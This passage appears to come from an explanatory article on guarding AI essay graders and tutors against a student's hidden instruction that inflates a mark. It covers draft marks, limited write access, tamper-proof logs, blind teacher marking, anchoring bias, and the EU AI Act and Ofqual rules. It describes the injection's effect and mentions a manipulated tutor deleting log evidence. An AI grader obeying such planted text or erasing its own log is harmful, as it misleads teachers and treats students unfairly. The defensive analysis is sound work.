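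A bare number is also hard for a teacher to check. The grader could instead fill in fixed fields, such as the number of sources cited and whether the essay has a conclusion, and a program could turn these into points. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest a similar format for a medical chatbot's summary of symptoms. A manipulated grader could still falsely report five sources, but a teacher can check that claim much faster than a score. Fixed fields would work poorly for criteria such as the quality of an argument.

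### Limited writing, with a log and an undo

A tutor with limited write permission can enter scores only in a practice column. The manipulated essay gets 20 there immediately, but its official mark doesn't change as long as practice scores can't affect it.

The log should record the exact text the tutor received, its full reply, the old score and the new one. A separate program has to keep this log, because a manipulated tutor that could edit it might remove the evidence. The undo function restores the old score, but the student will still have missed the practice they skipped by getting a perfect score on the first try.

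| Design | What the student can influence | What the hidden line achieves | Work left to the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback-only tutor | The comments | Undeserved praise; the official mark is 12 | All the marking |
| Draft mark | The proposed score and the reasons for it | A draft of 20; the official mark depends on the teacher's review | Checking each draft |
| Separate grader | The score, within fixed limits and only through the essay | A score of 20, which becomes official if nobody reviews it | Checking each score, with little explanation to go on |
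| Limited writing | The practice score | A practice score of 20 until somebody undoes it | Marking the work that counts and sometimes checking the log |

A school can combine these designs. The tutor could give comments and practice scores during the term, while a separate grader proposes draft marks for the final essays. A student could then talk freely to the tutor but influence the final mark only through the essay.

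### When the teacher sees the AI's score first

A teacher's approval protects the mark only if the teacher is willing to disagree with the AI. Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, can make teachers less willing to do so, as can anchoring, the related tendency to stay close to the first number one sees.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measured the influence of AI advice in pathology, where participants judged cases on their own and with the advice. The anchoring effect was about 0.5, so raising the AI's number by one point raised the person's answer by about half a point. People moved towards the advice whether it improved or worsened their judgement, and the effect appeared stronger under time pressure.

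If teachers reacted in the same way, a teacher who would have given the essay 12 would be drawn towards the draft of 20:

12 + 0.5 × (20 − 12) = 16

The teacher would have read the essay and lowered the mark, and the student would still have gained four points.

This is only an illustration. Comparable figures for marking are hard to find, and teachers may be less easily swayed than pathologists because they have a rubric. They might also dismiss a perfect score for an ordinary essay as a mistake. A student could avoid that by asking for 15 instead, which would raise the teacher's mark to 13.5 under the same assumption.

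In *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (2025), an engineering teacher compared the AI to a new teaching assistant that gives fast first comments, and said the final grading decisions remained the teacher's own. Statements like this suggest that teachers intend to check the AI's scores, but they don't show how often teachers correct a wrong one. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions, and a teacher with 150 draft marks to release on a Sunday evening is likely to be both. A school could measure the problem by mixing in a few essays with deliberately wrong draft marks and counting how many the teacher corrects.

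An AI grader's good record can make this worse by giving teachers less reason to look closely. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026) compared human marks on handwritten university exams with those from Claude Code, an AI agent made by Anthropic. The correlation was very high, at 0.97, but the AI gave 0.68 marks more on average. Correlation doesn't measure this bias, because adding the same amount to every mark leaves it unchanged.

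The study recommends that a human review every grade before it enters the official record, to protect students near a grade boundary. That is sensible, but a reviewer who sees the AI's mark first may reproduce some of the AI's bias.

### Making the review independent

The most direct remedy is for the teacher to mark first. *Beyond human subjectivity and error* proposes that an AI then score the same work, and that another person check any question where the two scores differ widely. In the example, the teacher's 12 and the AI's 20 would send the essay to a second marker, so a successful injection would lead to closer scrutiny. A smaller increase in the AI's score might not trigger this check, but it wouldn't help the student if the teacher's mark stands whenever the gap is small.

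The software should lock the teacher's mark before it shows the AI's. Participants in the pathology experiment made their own judgements first but still moved towards the AI's advice, so forming an opinion first isn't enough if the person can revise it freely.

This order saves no time on the first marking, so it makes most sense where the AI replaces a second human marker. Schools Week's *Ofqual boss ‘signals anxiety’ to DfE about AI in A-level coursework* reports that Sir Ian Bauckham, head of England's exam regulator, Ofqual, has told MPs that AI can help with this kind of quality control, for example by detecting unexpected patterns in examiners' marking.

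Blind sampling takes less of the teacher's time. The teacher marks a random selection of essays without seeing the AI's scores, then compares the two sets of scores. This gives a fair estimate of the AI's usual error but is a weak way to find a few cheats. If 3 of 300 essays contain a successful manipulation and the teacher marks 30 blind, there is only a 27% chance that the sample includes any of the three. Sampling works better against persistent cheating. If the teacher samples 10% of each assignment, a student who manipulates all ten assignments in a course has about a 65% chance of being sampled at least once.

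The grading software could also show teachers the extracted text beside the original page, with any invisible characters displayed as coloured blocks. This takes little work, and it would reveal the hidden line even to a teacher who did not doubt the score.

Another option is to send only unusual scores to a person, such as perfect marks, marks far above a student's previous work and marks close to a boundary. *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update*, from the e-Assessment Association, gives the example of an AI project that reached more than 91% agreement with benchmark marks across tens of thousands of responses and automatically sent responses to a person when its confidence was low. The association, a professional body for technology in assessment, has an interest in promoting such projects and doesn't name this one.

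Low confidence is a poor warning sign of manipulation. Williamson (2026) points out in *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for Ofqual, that an AI model's stated confidence doesn't necessarily match its accuracy. A hidden instruction can also make a grader more consistent. In the Taiwan course, the substituted mathematics task scored ten on all 20 runs, so a check for uncertain scores would probably not have flagged it.

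These remedies are mostly proposals with little evidence behind them, and only a trial with teachers and manipulated essays would show which ones work. Until then, the strongest case is for having teachers lock in their own mark before seeing the AI's score, because the score can't influence a mark that already exists.

### Appeals that reach a person

AI grading makes it more important that students can question a mark. In *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work*, a teacher of eleventh-grade English said students asked whether the AI's grade was accurate and what it meant. If the tutor handled these questions and could change the mark, students could use every appeal to try to manipulate the tutor.

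Human marking needs appeals too. Karjus and colleagues report that 51% of 69 appeals on Estonia's upper secondary essay exam led to a higher score in 2023, as did 60% of 96 appeals in 2024. Two human markers had already graded these essays. The appeals show that another review can correct real mistakes, but not that most marks were wrong, since only about 1% of students appealed each year.

A tutor can explain the rubric and help a student write an appeal, but a teacher should decide the appeal. The teacher should mark a clean copy of the work without seeing the AI's score, then give reasons based on the rubric. The AI's explanation isn't a reliable substitute for those reasons. Williamson describes current models as black boxes and warns that methods for explaining their output can mislead.

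Bauckham also told MPs that students taking important exams should be able to ask why they got a particular mark, and that appeals would be "complex and difficult" to run if AI had been the primary marker, according to Sky News' *'Cause for anxiety' over AI being used by students to cheat* (2026). For an appeal to be possible, the school needs to keep the submitted file, the rubric, the AI's full reply and any changes the teacher made.

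### What European law requires

The high-risk category in the EU's AI Act includes systems that evaluate learning outcomes to steer a student's learning, so a tutor that never gives an official mark could fall under the same rules as an exam grader.

These rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them to December 2027 through a package of amendments called the AI Omnibus, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains. SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the date for education as 2 December 2027. Systems used by public authorities may have until August 2030, according to the law firm Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, which could matter to state schools. Kennedys was writing before the EU adopted the changes, and noted that the proposal changed when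 the main duties apply but not what they require.

Article 14 of the Act, on human oversight, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or reverse the output. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. This includes protection against inputs designed to make a model fail, and a hidden instruction in an essay fits that description well. Because the Act requires only an appropriate level, an AI grader wouldn't necessarily violate it if one student fooled the system.

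Article 22 of the GDPR also gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law, but under the first two, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision. A mark that determines university entry probably has a significant effect, but a practice quiz almost certainly doesn't. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces this article with looser rules but keeps a right to human intervention in significant automated decisions.

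### The rules in England

Ofqual's position is stricter than a general duty of oversight. It told exam boards in September 2023 that using AI as the sole marker of students' work breaks its regulations. Ofqual (2024) says the main reason is the requirement for human judgement in marking, and also cites concerns about bias, inaccuracy and a lack of transparency. It doesn't count computer marking as AI if human experts set the marking rules and the software can't go beyond them, so ordinary multiple-choice marking is still allowed.

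The requirement for a human marker comes partly from Ofqual's definition of an assessor as "a person who undertakes marking or the review of marking", according to Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work*. Gateway, which awards regulated qualifications, applies the requirement to work that schools and colleges mark as well as to its own exams. Ofqual's rules don't cover everyday homework or university essays.

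In January 2026, Ofqual (2026) called AI promising for quality assurance and training markers, but "nowhere near ready to take over high stakes marking". It updated its policy in July and said its regulatory approach "remains the same". BATOD, a teachers' association, reposted the notice as *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*.

Guidance from the Joint Council for Qualifications, which represents the large exam boards, lets teachers use chatbots to help mark coursework, but never as the sole or primary means of marking, according to Head Topics' *Ofqual and JCQ Guidance Allows Teachers to Use AI Chatbots*. Will Van Reyk, director of innovation at St Paul's School in London, objected that there is no evidence that general chatbots can mark fairly.

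The government's position is less clear. In June 2025 the Department for Education published training materials that encouraged teachers to use AI only for low-stakes marking, such as quizzes and homework, and to check the results. Head Topics reports that the Education Secretary, Lucy Powell, has since told Parliament that she doesn't believe AI has a place in marking students' work.

### Human oversight is not a ban on write permission

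None of these rules mentions write permission to a gradebook. A duty of human oversight concerns whether a person can understand and change the AI's decision, not which program can save a mark, so a school can meet that duty without restricting write permission, and vice versa.

An AI tutor could enter a mark automatically, and a teacher could read the essay the next day and correct the mark before anyone relied on it. Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't clearly forbid this, because it lets oversight take the form of reversing an output. It does require two people to confirm a match from certain biometric identification systems before anyone acts on it. It has no such rule for grading, which suggests that lawmakers didn't intend to require approval of every mark in advance. Karjus and colleagues are right that the Act leaves little room for high-stakes grading without meaningful human control,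 but that control could come after the mark enters the gradebook.

Even if a tutor can't write to the gradebook, a teacher might click "release all" without opening any of the essays. The AI would then be the sole marker in practice, which Ofqual prohibits. In a 2023 case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A European court could apply the same reasoning to a draft mark that a teacher always accepts.

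It is unsettled how much human checking is enough. Williamson discusses having people mark all of the work again, mark only some of it, or monitor the statistics of the AI's scores, and calls how much human involvement is needed "a key regulatory question". If a school denies the AI write access to the gradebook, a person must act before a mark counts, but the school still has to give that person the time and information to disagree with the AI.
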